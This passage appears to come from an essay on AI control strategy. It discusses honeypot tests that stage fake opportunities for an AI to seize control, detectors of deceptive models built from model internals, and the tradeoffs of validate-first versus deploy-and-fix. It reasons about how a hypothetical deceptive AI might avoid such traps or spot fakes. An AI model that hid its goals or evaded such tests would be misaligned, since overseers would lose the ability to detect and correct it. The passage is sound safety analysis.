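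A developer can also stage false opportunities and see whether the system takes them. If only one apparent opportunity in 100 is real and the system can't tell which, acting on one would expose it 99 times out of 100, so it would have a strong reason to leave them all alone. This might keep the system under control even if the developer never learned what its goals were. But a chance to seize control of a country's infrastructure is hard to fake. Exact copies would probably all notice the same flaw in a fake, so the developer might learn little more from 1,000 runs of one staged scenario than from a single run.

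Examining a model's internals is more promising because it doesn't depend only on how the model behaves. But to test a detector, researchers need models they know to be deceptive, which they have to make deliberately or find among weaker systems. The detector then has to work on a stronger model that became deceptive in some other way. Validate-first therefore depends on lessons from one model applying to another just as much as deploy-and-fix does.

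Validate-first can limit the damage while the evidence is poor. A developer with ten copies in a closed laboratory can switch them off without disrupting any hospital's work. As with a staged rollout, that protection would last only until the developer released the system more widely.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that strict control over who may build advanced AI would leave many applications dependent on the same few models, so that one weakness could affect them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If Hubinger is right that advanced AIs will be nearly alike anyway, such control would reduce diversity only slightly. The experiments on language models suggest that having more developers would help somewhat, but much less than one would expect from the number of companies.
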